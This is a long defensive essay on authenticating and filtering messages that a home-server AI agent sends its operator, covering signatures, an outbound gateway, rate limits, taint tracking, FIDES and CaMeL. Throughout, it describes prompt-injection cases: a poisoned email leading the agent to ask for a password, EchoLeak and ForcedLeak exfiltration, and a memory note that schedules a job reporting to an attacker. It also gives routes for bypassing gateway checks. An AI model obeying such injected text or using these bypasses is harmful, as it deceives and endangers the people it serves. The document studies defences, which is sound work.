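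Anthropic has since tightened its checks so that its servers compare the system prompt, tools and messages before a block with those that produced it, according to *Preserved thinking*. The comparison applies to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, but only to accounts created on or after August 31, 2026 on Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. On four of the six models, only the account that created a block, or a linked account, can have it read.

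In principle, an investigator with the operator's account could now test a saved conversation by sending it back to the servers. If someone had altered M1 in the record, a reasoning block after M1 would no longer match, and the servers would return an error that the block "is bound to a different conversation".

That would reveal a change made after the later block. It wouldn't show that Claude wrote M1, because the runtime supplies the conversation history with each request. A runtime that inserted a false M1 before the next request would receive a new block bound to the false version. If M1 were the last message, no later block would cover it.

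A failed check doesn't prove forgery either. On January 23, 2026, a fault caused genuine blocks from one platform that offers Claude to fail the signature check on another. Anthropic's *Elevated errors* (2026) warned that some responses from that night might keep failing even after the fix.

Google attaches comparable data, called thought signatures, to Gemini output. Google's *Thought signatures* describes them as encrypted representations of the model's reasoning, which the runtime passes back to preserve context. For Gemini 3, Google requires them on tool calls in the current turn and returns an error if one is missing. When a model requests several tool calls at once, only the first has a signature.

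Ordinary text has weaker protection. The last part of a text reply may include a signature, but a runtime can leave it out of the next request without causing an error. Google also documents two placeholder values that switch off the check for tool calls, so that developers can insert calls that came from another model or that their own software carried out. Google discourages using these values, but they allow Gemini's servers to accept a conversation containing tool calls Gemini never made.

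These fields preserve the model's reasoning between requests. Neither company designed them to prove authorship, and Anthropic introduced its newer checks mainly to stop people from training rival models on Claude's reasoning. An operator who displayed "signed by Claude" based on such a field would be making a claim the field can't support.

### Signing each output, and inference in trusted hardware

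Sharif proposes that providers add the missing public-key signature to each output. The provider would sign a hash of the output together with the model's name and version, a hash of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the time, a nonce, a sequence number and identifiers for the deployment and the key. The signature could also cover a hash of the request. Anyone could then check the output against the provider's published keys.

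For M1, this would be much better evidence than a reasoning block. But an attacker with an account at the same provider could still get a genuine signature on M3's text by asking the model to repeat it word for word. Sharif recognizes this risk and suggests limiting the number of requests and using the request hash, which helps only if the person checking has the request that the operator's runtime actually sent. None of the signed fields identifies the customer.

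The proposal is an early-stage Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Sharif, of the company CyberSecAI, submitted this first version alone on March 31, 2026, and it was due to expire on October 2. According to the draft, no production system signs each output in this way.

Anyone checking an output has to rebuild the signed data from the response and its headers, but the headers listed in the draft omit the model version and the deployment identifier. The draft also has no rule like RFC 8785 for turning the fields into bytes.

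Even a finished version would require trust in the provider, which could sign the output of a cheaper model and name an expensive one. Attested inference is meant to reduce that trust. The provider runs the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that even the machine's administrator isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. The evidence builds up as follows:

1. The processor computes a hash of the software that it loads into the protected area.
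2. That software creates a signing key, and the private half never leaves the area.
3. The processor signs a statement containing the hash and the public key, using a key that its manufacturer installed.
4. The customer checks the statement with the manufacturer's public key and compares the hash with the one for the expected software.
5. The customer then uses the public key in the statement to check signatures on the model's outputs.

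The customer now relies on the processor's manufacturer and on whoever reviewed the software. The software's hash must also cover the model's weights, or the software must check them. Otherwise, the provider could load a different model into the approved program. Sharif's draft reserves a field for such a statement, with Nvidia's H100 chip as the example, but its instructions for checking the full chain don't include examining the statement.

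This approach is further along than the draft because the hardware is already on sale. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, reviewed 20 mechanisms for overseeing AI models in use and found that the underlying technology for 15 of them was in commercial production. But Ansari found none of the 20 adequate against a highly capable state-level organization running the model. Ansari also lists subverting attestation among the threats from companies that deploy models.

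Ansari based the ratings on major commercial providers, so they are weak evidence about a model running on a family's own server. A careful organization could build attested inference now, but an operator can't yet assume that a hosted model includes it.

M4 would pass even with perfect attestation, because the model did produce those words, in the right software and on genuine hardware.

### Edits after the model call

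A provider's signature covers the output as the provider sent it, but the operator rarely receives that output unchanged. OpenClaw removes its fixed acknowledgement from some replies, and Hermes adds a header to scheduled messages. Runtimes may also convert formatting or split long replies. After any of these changes, the provider's signature won't verify against the delivered text.

ArkForge's *Agent Output Mutation* (2026) lists further causes, including software that shortens long text, removes personal data, reformats JSON or lets a reviewer edit a reply before approval. ArkForge sells a service that records outputs. Its article gives no data on how often this happens, but the mechanism follows directly from how hashes work.

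A broken signature doesn't show whether an edit was harmless. It looks the same whether a program converted M1's straight quotation marks to curly ones, which leaves the meaning unchanged, or cut M1 off after "Delete them", which turns a question into an instruction.

ArkForge recommends recording the output before any other software handles it. In its example, the runtime (the program surrounding the agent) sends the result to ArkForge's service once the agent finishes its work. The record would expose later edits but not anything that happened inside the runtime beforehand, because the service records whatever the runtime submits.

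When a runtime edits a model's output before sending it to the operator, it can preserve the connection between the two versions by keeping both. It stores the original with any signature from the provider, records the name and version of the edit, and signs an envelope for the edited text with the reasoning process's key. If the edit is deterministic, an investigator can rerun it on the original and check whether the result matches the edited text.

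This fails when a person edits the text or a second model summarizes it, because nobody can rerun the edit and expect the same words. The tag should then name that person or process as the author, instead of the model that wrote the first version. The reasoning process should also sign only after all edits are finished.

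## Restricting what the outbound queue accepts and sends

A valid signature shows which key signed a message, but it doesn't limit what the holder of that key can send. Code that takes over the backup script could sign any number of messages asking for a password. The gateway can enforce limits on each writer as long as every message has to pass through it and no other program has the credentials for the operator's chat or email channel.

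GitHub runs coding agents under a similar arrangement. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) lists among its design principles that agents should not hold secrets and that the system should "stage and vet all writes". The *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) describes the mechanism. The agent has a read-only token, so to open an issue or post a comment it submits a structured request. A server in a separate container checks the request's fields and appends it to a file. Another job, which has permission to write to GitHub, then reads the file, cleans up the text, enforces limits and carries out the request. An attacker who takes over the agent can submit bad requests but has no token for posting directly.

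In NanoClaw, the host process owns the chat connections. The runtime sends only the text that the model places in a block addressed to a named destination, and treats the rest as scratch notes. A scheduled task can send messages only through the `send_message` tool. *AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter version for a whole operating system. Its gateway keeps all keys, tokens and session cookies. The agent can't open a network connection and can only call functions that the operator's policy includes, such as one for sending a message.

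### The order of the checks

On the home server, the gateway can process each message in this order:

1. Identify the writer from the user ID that the kernel reports.
2. Verify the signature and the rest of the envelope, including the body hash and sequence number.
3. Check that this writer may send this type of message.
4. Check the recipient, and look up the recipient's address in the gateway's own settings.
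5. Check the content against the writer's rules.
6. Check how many messages the writer has sent recently.
7. Check that the message has not expired.
8. Send the message, hold it or reject it, and log the decision.

Neither holding nor rejecting a message delivers its text to the phone. Holding moves the message to quarantine, a directory that only the operator can open. Rejecting returns an error to the writer and keeps only a log entry.

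An earlier version of NanoClaw combined the first and fourth checks. According to NanoClaw's *IPC system*, each group of chats had its own message directory. The host identified the group from the directory's path, not from the file's contents, and then checked whether that group was allowed to write to the chat named in the file. One privileged group could write to any chat. GitHub's specification is stricter about recipients, because an agent can choose where its comment goes only if the workflow's author has explicitly allowed any target.

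The gateway has to check the signature before the rate. Otherwise, an attacker could submit forged messages in the backup script's name until the script's daily allowance ran out, and the gateway would then refuse the real M2. For a similar reason, the sample code for email agents published by Nylas, a company whose product gives programs access to email accounts, checks the recipient before the rate, so that a refused message doesn't count toward the limit.

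The gateway checks a message's expiry time when the message arrives and again as the last check before sending, because a message can wait in quarantine for hours before the operator releases it.

If a message passes the envelope checks but breaks a content or rate rule, the gateway should still record its sequence number. Otherwise, the writer's next message would appear to follow a gap, and the gateway would warn the operator about a deletion that never happened.

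### A policy for each writer

The operator could give the home server this policy, with numbers chosen only as examples:

| Writer | What it may send | Limit in 24 hours | What happens to other messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup script | A failure alert with a time and one of five reasons | 4 | The gateway holds them and sends a fixed notice |
| Reasoning process | Up to 500 characters of free text, with no links, phone numbers or attachments and no requests for passwords, codes or sign-ins | 20 | The gateway holds them and sends a fixed notice |
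| Jobs that the agent created | The same as the reasoning process | Shared with the reasoning process | The same |
| Unsigned file | Nothing | 0 | The gateway holds the file and sends a fixed notice |
| Gateway | Fixed notices | One immediate notice per writer, then one daily total | Not applicable |

The agent's jobs share its limit because otherwise the agent could get a larger allowance by creating more jobs.

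Only the operator should be able to relax this policy. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) proposes two levels of rules for an agent's access to data. The owner of the data sets the maximum, and a second policy for each agent can only reduce it. The paper applies this to tool calls, but it suits messages too. For example, the agent could lower its own limit to five messages overnight but could not raise it to 50. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a company gateway with a related rule, under which labels that a caller attaches to a request never increase its quota or permissions. On the home server, a message that a writer marks "urgent" would get no extra allowance.

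**Templates.** The backup script submits only two values, such as `time: 03:00` and `reason: disk_not_mounted`, and the gateway inserts them into a template to produce M2, "Backup failed at 03:00. External disk not mounted." An attacker with the script's key can choose one of five reasons and one of the day's 1,440 minutes, which makes 7,200 possible messages. None of them contains a link or the attacker's own wording.

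The template also stops an agent from putting text into the script's error message through a folder name. But it can't describe a failure the operator didn't foresee, so one of the five reasons should be "Other error. See the log on the server." The script signs the values and not the sentence, so the gateway should log which version of the template it used. An investigator can then reconstruct what the operator read.

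A rule against links in free text works only if the gateway detects everything the phone will treat as a link. Many chat apps turn even a bare web address into one. In 2025, the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot exploited this kind of mismatch, as latentdynamics recounts in *Semantic transactions*. A hidden prompt made Copilot write a link split across two lines. Copilot's filter didn't recognize it, but the chat program did, and the user's browser then sent private data to the attacker's server.

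Allowing links to approved domains is also risky. In the ForcedLeak attack on Salesforce's Agentforce, the list of trusted domains included one that had expired, and the researchers bought it for five dollars. Both attacks leaked data instead of deceiving an operator, but the same gaps would let a phishing link through. The home server's gateway can close these gaps by sending plain text, refusing anything a phone might turn into a link, and inserting any necessary links itself from a short list the operator maintains.

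**Requests for credentials.** A program can detect web addresses more reliably than requests for passwords. A list of forbidden words would catch "sign in" in M3 and M4 but miss "the storage account needs reconnecting". It would also hold a harmless message reporting that no passwords had changed. Nylas acknowledges in its guidance on email agents that fixed rules can't account for meaning, so an approved recipient can still get a harmful message.

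An unsigned file could appear in the queue if the directory had the wrong permissions, or if the operator kept a separate directory for older scripts. The gateway's notice might read, "The gateway is holding an unsigned message that arrived at 02:14. Review it on the server." The notice should not quote the message or include the file's name, because the attacker chooses both and could name a file after a phishing site. The quarantine page should display the message as plain text so the operator can't click any links while reviewing it.

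Under this policy, M1 and M2 reach the phone. The gateway holds M3 because it has no signature and M4 because it contains a link. But the attacker behind M4 can send another email that leads the agent to write "Please check that the storage account still accepts your password." That sentence breaks no rule the gateway can reliably enforce, so the gateway would send it unless it also took into account what the model had read.

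### A compromised job with 200 messages

Suppose that at 01:00 an attacker takes over the backup script's account and submits 200 messages in ten minutes, all signed with the script's real key. In 120 of them, the attacker puts M3's text in the reason field. The other 80 are properly formed alerts that the external disk isn't mounted.

| Messages | Result |
|---|---|
| 120 with M3's text | The gateway holds them at the content check, and they don't count toward the limit |
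| First 4 proper alerts | The gateway sends them |
| Other 76 proper alerts | The gateway holds them at the rate check |

The operator receives six messages. Four are the false alerts, one is a notice that the gateway is holding a message from the backup script, and the last, which arrives the next morning, gives a total: "The gateway held 196 messages from the backup script." The link in M3 never reaches the phone.

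The right limit depends on the writer. Nylas's sample code allows 50 messages an hour and 200 a day for each mailbox, which may suit an agent that answers customers. With that limit and no template, the attacker could deliver all 200 messages in a little over three hours.

If the gateway's daily count resets at midnight, an attacker can send four messages at 23:59 and four more at 00:01. Counting over the previous 24 hours prevents this. Nylas recommends resetting the count at a fixed time, but its sample code counts over the previous 24 hours. The sample also keeps the count in memory, so restarting the program clears it. The home server's gateway should store its count on disk.

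An attacker can still send four false alerts a day without exceeding the limit or triggering a notice. These could lead the family to ignore real alerts, or make them more likely to believe a phishing email about the storage account. The attacker can also suppress a real alert, because they control the script that should report the failure.

A faulty script can cause a similar problem without an attacker. If a bug makes it send four alerts about a minor error at 01:00, the gateway will hold its 03:00 alert about a failed backup. The morning total could include the reason from the script's latest held alert, which is safe to repeat because it comes from the fixed list.

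### The transactional outbox

Besides refusing bad messages, the gateway has to handle good ones correctly when the runtime crashes. For M1, the agent has to record in its task database that it is waiting for an answer about the duplicate photos, and it has to send the question. If it saves the record first and the runtime crashes before the question is sent, the agent waits for an answer to a question that nobody received. If it sends the question first and the runtime crashes before the record is saved, the operator may reply "delete them" to an agent with no record of having asked.

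Software engineers call this the dual-write problem, and the transactional outbox solves it. The agent writes the task record and the message to the same database in one transaction, so the database saves both or neither. A separate relay then sends the message. If the program crashes right after the transaction, the message waits in the outbox and goes out on restart. arc42's *Transactional Outbox* illustrates this with a paid order. Richardson adds that the relay has to preserve the order of the messages.

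A directory of files like TinyFat's provides only part of this protection. The message file survives an email outage, but the agent saves its task record separately, so a crash can still leave one without the other.

The home server needs a longer procedure, because the reasoning process can't write to the gateway's queue directly:

1. The reasoning process saves the task record and the signed message in its own database in one transaction.
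2. A relay submits the message to the gateway, and repeats the attempt until the gateway confirms that it has the message.
3. The gateway saves the message, its sequence number and the new rate count in one transaction, and then confirms.
4. If the same message arrives again because the confirmation got lost, the gateway recognizes the message identifier and confirms again without sending a second copy.

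Without the last step, the gateway would treat the repeat as a replay attack, because its sequence number would no longer be new.

The gateway can still send a duplicate if it crashes while sending a message. Richardson recommends that receivers track message identifiers and ignore repeats, which works for programs but not for a person reading messages on a phone. Some services can filter out repeats for the operator. Nylas's email interface accepts an idempotency key, a value that stays the same each time a program retries a request. If the key repeats, Nylas returns the original result and doesn't send the email again. In OpenClaw, the code for a chat platform can include a function that checks with the platform whether an interrupted message arrived, and the runtime resends the message only if the check shows that it didn't.

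*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) extends the outbox from a single message to a whole task. Its runtime holds every outgoing action until it has checked the task's complete sequence of steps, including which results led to which actions. This check can reveal a problem that no single message shows, such as a summary containing information the agent took from a secret file several steps earlier.

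The team tested Cordon on 45 risky tasks. Without it, the agent carried out the forbidden action every time. Stand-ins for existing kinds of defense stopped 14 of these actions in advance and detected five afterward, while Cordon stopped all 45. Because the team designed the tasks around the kinds of risk that Cordon addresses and built the stand-ins itself, the results are weak evidence of how Cordon compares with commercial products. Cordon protects only against actions that pass through it.

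### When a check fails

A failed check doesn't always mean an attack. Suppose an update damages the backup script's key, and then the backup fails. M2 arrives without a valid signature, just as M3 would. The gateway has three main options:

| Response to a failed check | M2 with a damaged key | M3 |
|---|---|---|
| Block the message silently | The family doesn't learn that the backup failed | The family never sees it |
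| Send it with the label "unverified" | The alert arrives | The phishing link arrives, and the label is the only protection |
| Hold it and send a fixed alarm | The family learns that the script tried to report something | The family learns that an unidentified program tried to send something |

The second option lets an attacker decide whether the checks matter, since anyone can produce a message that fails them. Nylas advises blocking a message whenever a check fails or can't run. That makes sense for an email to a customer, which can usually wait, but less sense for an alarm.

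OpenClaw lets the developers of a chat connection choose what happens when the runtime can't save a message before sending it. The runtime doesn't send the message if the setting is "required", but sends it directly if the setting is "best_effort". These settings are about reliability, but a similar fallback could create a security hole. If the home server's gateway sent messages directly whenever its database was unavailable, an attacker could fill the disk to bypass every check that depends on the database.

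The fixed alarm is usually the best compromise. It needs only an identity from the kernel, the gateway's clock and a sentence the operator wrote in advance. The gateway must not take the writer's name from the failed message, or M3 could trigger an alarm in the backup script's name. An attacker can still trigger alarms to annoy the family, so the policy limits alarms to one immediate notice per writer and a daily total.

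If the gateway itself stops, it can't send an alarm. It could therefore send a status message every morning at 08:00, such as "Gateway running. Last successful backup: 03:04. Messages held: 0." If the message didn't come, the family would have a reason to investigate.

People are bad at noticing when a message doesn't arrive, so a program should watch for this. Inside the machine, NanoClaw's runtime updates a heartbeat file as the model works, and by default the host stops a container whose heartbeat is more than 30 minutes old. The gateway's watcher has to run somewhere other than the home server, because a power cut there would stop both programs. A small service outside the home could receive a signed check-in every hour and, after two missed check-ins, use its own account to send one fixed sentence to the phone.

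An attacker who cuts the internet connection can trigger that warning, and so can an ordinary outage. An attacker who takes over the gateway can do worse by keeping the check-ins going while blocking everything else.

### Other routes to the operator

All of these rules fail if the attacker can reach the operator without using the gateway. Code on the home server could try several routes:

| Route | What closes it |
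|---|---|
| Read the agent's Telegram token and post with it | Only the gateway's account can read the token |
| Post to Telegram or send email from the server with an account the attacker created | A firewall lets only the gateway reach chat and mail services |
| Use a tool that notifies people, such as a calendar invitation or a comment that mentions the operator | The operator removes the tool or sends its requests through the gateway |

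The first step is to move the token out of the runtime's configuration on the home server. The operator should also replace the token in case someone has already copied it.

The operator also has to be careful with proxies that add credentials to an agent's requests. Anthropic describes this design for Claude Code, where a proxy outside the agent's environment inserts an API key so that the agent never sees it. This protects the key from theft, but the agent can still use whatever access the proxy provides. If the proxy added the Telegram token to any request to Telegram, the attacker could post as the agent without reading the token.

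Network restrictions can close the second route, but they may be off by default. NanoClaw's containers have ordinary internet access unless the operator turns on a lockdown setting. According to NanoClaw's *Hardening*, this setting places containers on an internal network whose only exit is a credential gateway, and the agent lacks permission to change the network. If NanoClaw can't set up the lockdown, it doesn't start the agent. Traffic can still leave through the gateway, so the operator has to check whether the gateway forwards requests to chat platforms.

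NVIDIA's NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside a restricted environment, instead blocks every outbound connection by default unless its policy lists the destination, according to NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Best Practices*. But the default list includes Telegram and GitHub, according to NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026). OpenClaw needs Telegram access to send its own messages, but on the home server the gateway sends them, so the operator should remove Telegram from the agent's list. GitHub is harder to remove if the agent works on code, and a GitHub comment that mentions the operator can trigger an email to them.

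Kodathala's gateway could not control a runtime's built-in tools, and Kodathala ranks three ways to close such gaps. The strongest is a credential broker, which keeps all secrets on the gateway and inserts them into a request only after approving it. The second strongest is an internal network with the gateway as its only exit.

That ranking also makes sense for messages to an operator. An agent that reads the web needs broad internet access, so malicious code can usually contact the attacker's server, and that server can message the operator. But without the agent's token, the server has to send the message from a different account. Nothing installed on the home server can block that message, so the operator has to notice the unfamiliar account.

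## Correctly signed messages that mislead

Neither signatures nor content rules reliably stop M4, because the reasoning process wrote the message and the attacker can get the agent to make the same request without a link. The gateway needs information about whether the model had read a stranger's email before writing such a message to treat it differently from an ordinary question like M1.

A signature is evidence that a message came from a particular writer and that nobody has changed it since, but it isn't evidence that the message is true. A correctly signed message can be false because an outsider misled the model, as in M4, or even when no outsider was involved.

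### Tracing what the model had read

A taint is a mark showing that untrusted content contributed to a piece of data or a message. Programmers have long used taints to find where untrusted input reaches a dangerous command. In an agent, the runtime marks each item as it arrives and copies the marks to anything the model produces from it.

Maloyan and Namiot give each incoming item a source tag with three parts: the channel it came through, the person it came from and the device. The owner decides which combinations of person and device to trust. In their notation, τ(*b*) is the set of source tags that item *b* received on arrival, and Π(*b*) is the set of all source tags that contributed to it. When the model or the runtime makes a new item from *b*₁ to *b*ₙ, the union rule gives

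Π(*f*(*b*₁, …, *b*ₙ)) = τ(*b*₁) ∪ Π(*b*₁) ∪ … ∪ τ(*b*ₙ) ∪ Π(*b*ₙ)

The symbol ∪ denotes the union of two sets, which contains everything in either. A set of tags combined this way can gain tags but never lose any, so the model can't remove an email's tag by summarizing or rewording the email.

For M4, the calculation is short:

1. The operator's checklist has the tag *o* = (direct, owner, owner's device).
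2. The poisoned email has the tag *e* = (email, unknown sender, mail server).
3. The model writes M4 with both in its context, so Π(M4) = {*o*} ∪ {*e*} = {*o*, *e*}.
4. The operator trusts *o* but not *e*, so M4 is tainted.

All of M1's tags are trusted if the model has read only the checklist and the family's own files. M2 comes from a script that reads no outside text. M3 never passes through the model. It has no source tags, so it counts as untrusted under Maloyan and Namiot's rule.

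The runtime's code has to fill in the tags, because a model misled by an email might also leave that email out of its list of sources. This works for M4, where the attacker has influenced the model's output but hasn't taken over the runtime.

The rule counts everything in the model's context, including items that may have had no effect on the message. In an ordinary program, a tracker can follow each value from one instruction to the next. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) explains why this doesn't work for language models, which may rewrite or summarize untrusted text, or use it to choose a later tool call. Maloyan and Namiot therefore count everything that has appeared in the context since the session began.

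### Emails that contain no instruction

*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) describes "judgment manipulation", in which hostile content steers an agent's reasoning without any explicit instruction. The email behind M4 could state that the storage provider now requires a new sign-in before each backup. A filter that looks for commands would find none, but the union rule would still give M4 the tag *e*, because the rule depends on where text came from, not how the attacker phrased it.

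*We regret to inform you the agent did exactly what you asked* (Kaplan, 2026) shows in a small demonstration how false statements can change an agent's answers. Kaplan set up an assistant for an invented logistics company. It answered each question using the five most relevant notices from an internal feed. Kaplan then added false notices about 50 facts, such as which carrier may ship expensive electronics. Each notice began with the question an employee would probably ask, so that the search would rank it highly.

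All 50 target answers changed when each question had five false notices, but some did not change with only one. Kaplan, who works for a security company that sells monitoring for agents, calls the set-up contrived. At least one of the notices also included an instruction to ignore older entries, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of false statements.

Kaplan suggests judging a message by history as well as source. If the assistant had named one carrier 41 times and a new notice led it to name another, the change would be a reason to check. Similarly, the home server could record that the storage account has never before needed a new sign-in.

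Taint doesn't show that a message is false. If the storage provider really did require a new sign-in and sent an email saying so, the agent's message would have the same tags as M4.

### The health check that reported to an attacker

Maloyan and Namiot developed the union rule for attacks that lie dormant in an agent's memory. In their main example, the emailed health check, the owner asks the agent to schedule a job, and the agent, working from a stored note, schedules one that reports to the attacker's address.

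The owner asked for the job, so a check on who made the request would pass, but the owner never chose the address. Security researchers call this a confused deputy, meaning a program with legitimate authority that an outsider tricks into misusing it. The union rule exposes the problem because the scheduled job inherits both the memory note's tag, *e*, and the tag on the owner's request, *o*.

Maloyan and Namiot tested whether a warning inside the model's context would prevent this. They gave a model OpenClaw's security notice, the owner's request, and the stored note wrapped in OpenClaw's markers for untrusted content. In 19 of 20 trials, the model produced a valid request for a scheduled job that reported to the attacker's address, and in the other it returned an empty object. In a two-stage version, 7 of 10 trials ended with the outcome the attacker wanted.

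These were small preliminary tests with one model, which the paper doesn't name. Maloyan and Namiot conclude only that the warning did not prevent the attack by itself. They plan a larger study with at least 200 runs for each combination of attack and defense. It will also measure how much the defense interferes with 50 harmless tasks.

#### A gate outside the model

The proposed remedy is a gate that the model can't influence. The gate checks every consequential action, such as sending a message, writing a file or changing a schedule. It allows the action only if every source tag is trusted or the owner has approved that exact action. It refuses if it can't list all the sources, or if the action changes something and isn't on its list of known types.

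A hash ties each approval to one exact action by covering the action's type, sources, arguments, target and device. The approval also has an expiry time and a random number that the gate accepts only once. Without that number, one approval of a payment would authorize the same payment repeatedly until the approval expired. Approvals arrive through a separate, hardware-protected channel that the model cannot write to.

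Maloyan and Namiot prove that every action passing the gate has only trusted sources or a fresh approval from the owner. The proof depends on seven assumptions, each of which could fail on a real machine:

| Assumption | How it could fail on the home server |
|---|---|
| Every read or write of a tracked item goes through one of ten checkpoints, called hooks | A tool fetches a web page without telling the runtime |
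| Tags come from each item's authenticated source, and the model can't edit them | The mail program accepts a forged sender address |
| The gate can list everything that contributed to an action, or it refuses the action | The runtime shortens a long conversation and loses the email's tag |
| Approvals arrive only through a channel that the model can't write to | The operator approves actions in a chat where the agent can also post |
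| The runtime checks for itself who issued an approval | The runtime believes a name typed into the approval |
| The record of used approvals survives restarts, and no two approvals share a number | The record is only in memory, so a restart makes an old approval valid again |
| The hash function has no practical collisions, and the runtime encodes each action in one fixed way | Two different actions produce the same bytes |

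Even if all seven hold, the proof doesn't cover a trusted person who is wrong or whose account an attacker has taken over. If the operator trusts a relative's mailbox and an attacker sends the poisoned email from it, M4 has only trusted tags.

Nobody has deployed the gate. Maloyan and Namiot published code for its decision rule and an adapter that connects part of it to simplified copies of OpenClaw's scheduling functions. The adapter covers five of the ten hooks: incoming content, writing to memory, reading from memory, preparing a tool call and changing the schedule. In their tests, it blocked the attacker's scheduled job and allowed one that came only from the owner. It could not check M4 because it lacks the hook for outgoing messages.

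A gate for messages to the operator would also need to respond differently from a gate for payments. If it refused M4 until the operator approved it, the operator would have to read M4 to decide. The gateway on the home server could instead use the source tags to choose how to deliver each message. It could send a message with only trusted tags as free text and replace a tainted one with a fixed notice, such as "The agent has a message based on an outside email. Review it on the server."

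### Whether one email taints every message

One objection is that an agent that reads email will soon taint every message it sends, so the warning won't help the operator tell messages apart. Suppose the home server's agent keeps one session open all day. If it reads a stranger's email at 08:00, the union rule gives M1 the tag *e* at 17:00, even though the email had nothing to do with photos. The agent's memory makes this worse, because a note based on an email can taint a session that begins weeks later.

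Researchers call this label creep. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated how far the arrangement of agents can limit it. They generated random tasks, with 20 tool calls each in most experiments, and divided the calls among several agents. Some calls introduced a "sensitive" label, which spread to every agent that received the labeled information. They counted how many of a task's calls introduced the label or ran under it, since a strict policy might block those calls.

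The label spread least when agents that needed each other's results could communicate directly. When a central coordinator passed the results along, it picked up the label and spread it further. With four sensitive calls out of 20, the share of calls labeled was about five percentage points higher with a coordinator than under the best possible arrangement. Assigning the sensitive tools to a few agents and using more agents overall both reduced the spread, although adding agents could make the number of connections to monitor grow with the square of the number of agents.

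None of these arrangements stopped the label from spreading, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need declassification, a controlled way to remove a label. Their simulation used no language models, and its labels marked secrets rather than untrusted text. Both kinds of label spread by the same union-like rule, but the exact percentages may not apply to a real agent.

#### Separate sessions

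On the home server, the operator could run the inbox check and the photo work in separate sessions with separate memories. M4 would come from the inbox session and have the tag *e*, while M1 would come from the photo session and stay clean. The photo session would also have to treat pictures from outside the family as untrusted, since a stranger can choose their file names.

This makes the agent less useful. If a relative emails to ask the family to keep every copy of the wedding photos, the request won't reach the photo session. The operator can type it into that session, which makes the operator the source of the request. This is a simple form of declassification, and it works only if the operator has read the request and agrees with it.

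A finer method would tag a message only with the items that influenced it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) cites research that looks for the smallest part of the context that leads to a similar response, then regenerates the response from that part alone. *Ghost in the Agent* presents NeuroTaint, a tool that reconstructs such influences afterward from an agent's records. It could help an investigator, but it runs too late to stop M4 from reaching the phone.

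#### FIDES

Costa and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a system called FIDES that keeps untrusted text out of the main model's context. For an inbox check, it works like this:

1. A tool fetches an email. Because the email is less trusted than the current context, FIDES stores its text in a variable and shows the main model only the variable's name.
2. The main model can pass the variable to another tool without seeing the contents. It can also ask a second model, which has no tools, a question about them.
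3. FIDES stores the second model's answer in a new variable that has the email's label. The main model can require a particular kind of answer, such as yes or no.
4. If the main model needs the answer to decide what to do next, it can open the variable. A policy determines whether an answer of that kind may influence later actions.

A yes-or-no answer leaves an attacker little room to pass on an instruction, so Costa and colleagues allow policies to accept such an answer even when it comes from untrusted text. On the home server, the second model could answer whether an email asks the operator to do anything. If the answer was yes, the gateway would send a fixed notice telling the operator to open the mail program. The attacker could trigger the notice but not change its wording. But the operator would lose the agent's summary, which may be why they let the agent read email at all.

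The version of FIDES that Costa and colleagues tested would not stop M4. They treat replies to the user as inconsequential, so the policy checks only tool calls. They note that a developer can add a check on replies. One of their example policies for sending messages requires a trusted recipient but permits untrusted text. M4 satisfies that policy because it goes to the right recipient, the operator.

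The FIDES evaluation used AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attack goals in four simulated workplaces. Without policy checks, a basic agent let 152 attacks succeed. With the checks on, no attacks succeeded against either the basic agent or FIDES. But this count excludes attacks that change only the text an agent produces, such as M4.

The checks also blocked legitimate work. This table shows the percentage of ordinary tasks that each version completed with OpenAI's GPT-4o when there was no attack:

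| Simulated workplace | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Three of the four figures in the middle column are far below those of the unprotected agent, which supports the objection about label creep. FIDES recovered part of the loss, completing about 50% of the tasks on average across the four workplaces, compared with 42% for the basic agent with checks and 84% for the basic agent without them. Its lead over the basic agent with checks grew from 8 points to 16 with o1, a stronger reasoning model. Some failures were intended, such as refusing to make a payment on the instructions in a file.

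Both models are now old, and Costa and colleagues left the restricted answers out of this test because few of the tasks needed them. The figures therefore don't show how well an inbox check with yes-or-no answers would work.

#### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, goes further by planning before it reads anything untrusted. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model, which has no tools, processes untrusted text when the program needs it. The software that runs the program tracks where each value came from and can check a policy before each tool call.

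For the inbox check, the program might fetch the new emails, have the second model summarize them and send the summary to the operator. The poisoned email can't add a step to this program, such as reading a password file, but it can still affect the summary. M4 would therefore reach the gateway unless a policy also restricted text that came from email.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks while keeping comparable task performance. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) measured a larger loss of performance in systems where one agent delegates work to others. Ilia Shumailov, a member of that team, had also worked on CaMeL.

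They ran five models on a version of AgentDojo adapted for several agents. On average, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL and in 0.2% when each agent used it. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced the task success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures happened because a program written in advance couldn't add a step when the data turned out to require one.

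Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends partly on how well a model resists attacks without CaMeL. On its own, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in this benchmark, while 36.1% succeeded against GPT-4.1. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating GPT-5.5 as immune, because attackers who adapt their methods have succeeded against every leading model in a large public test.

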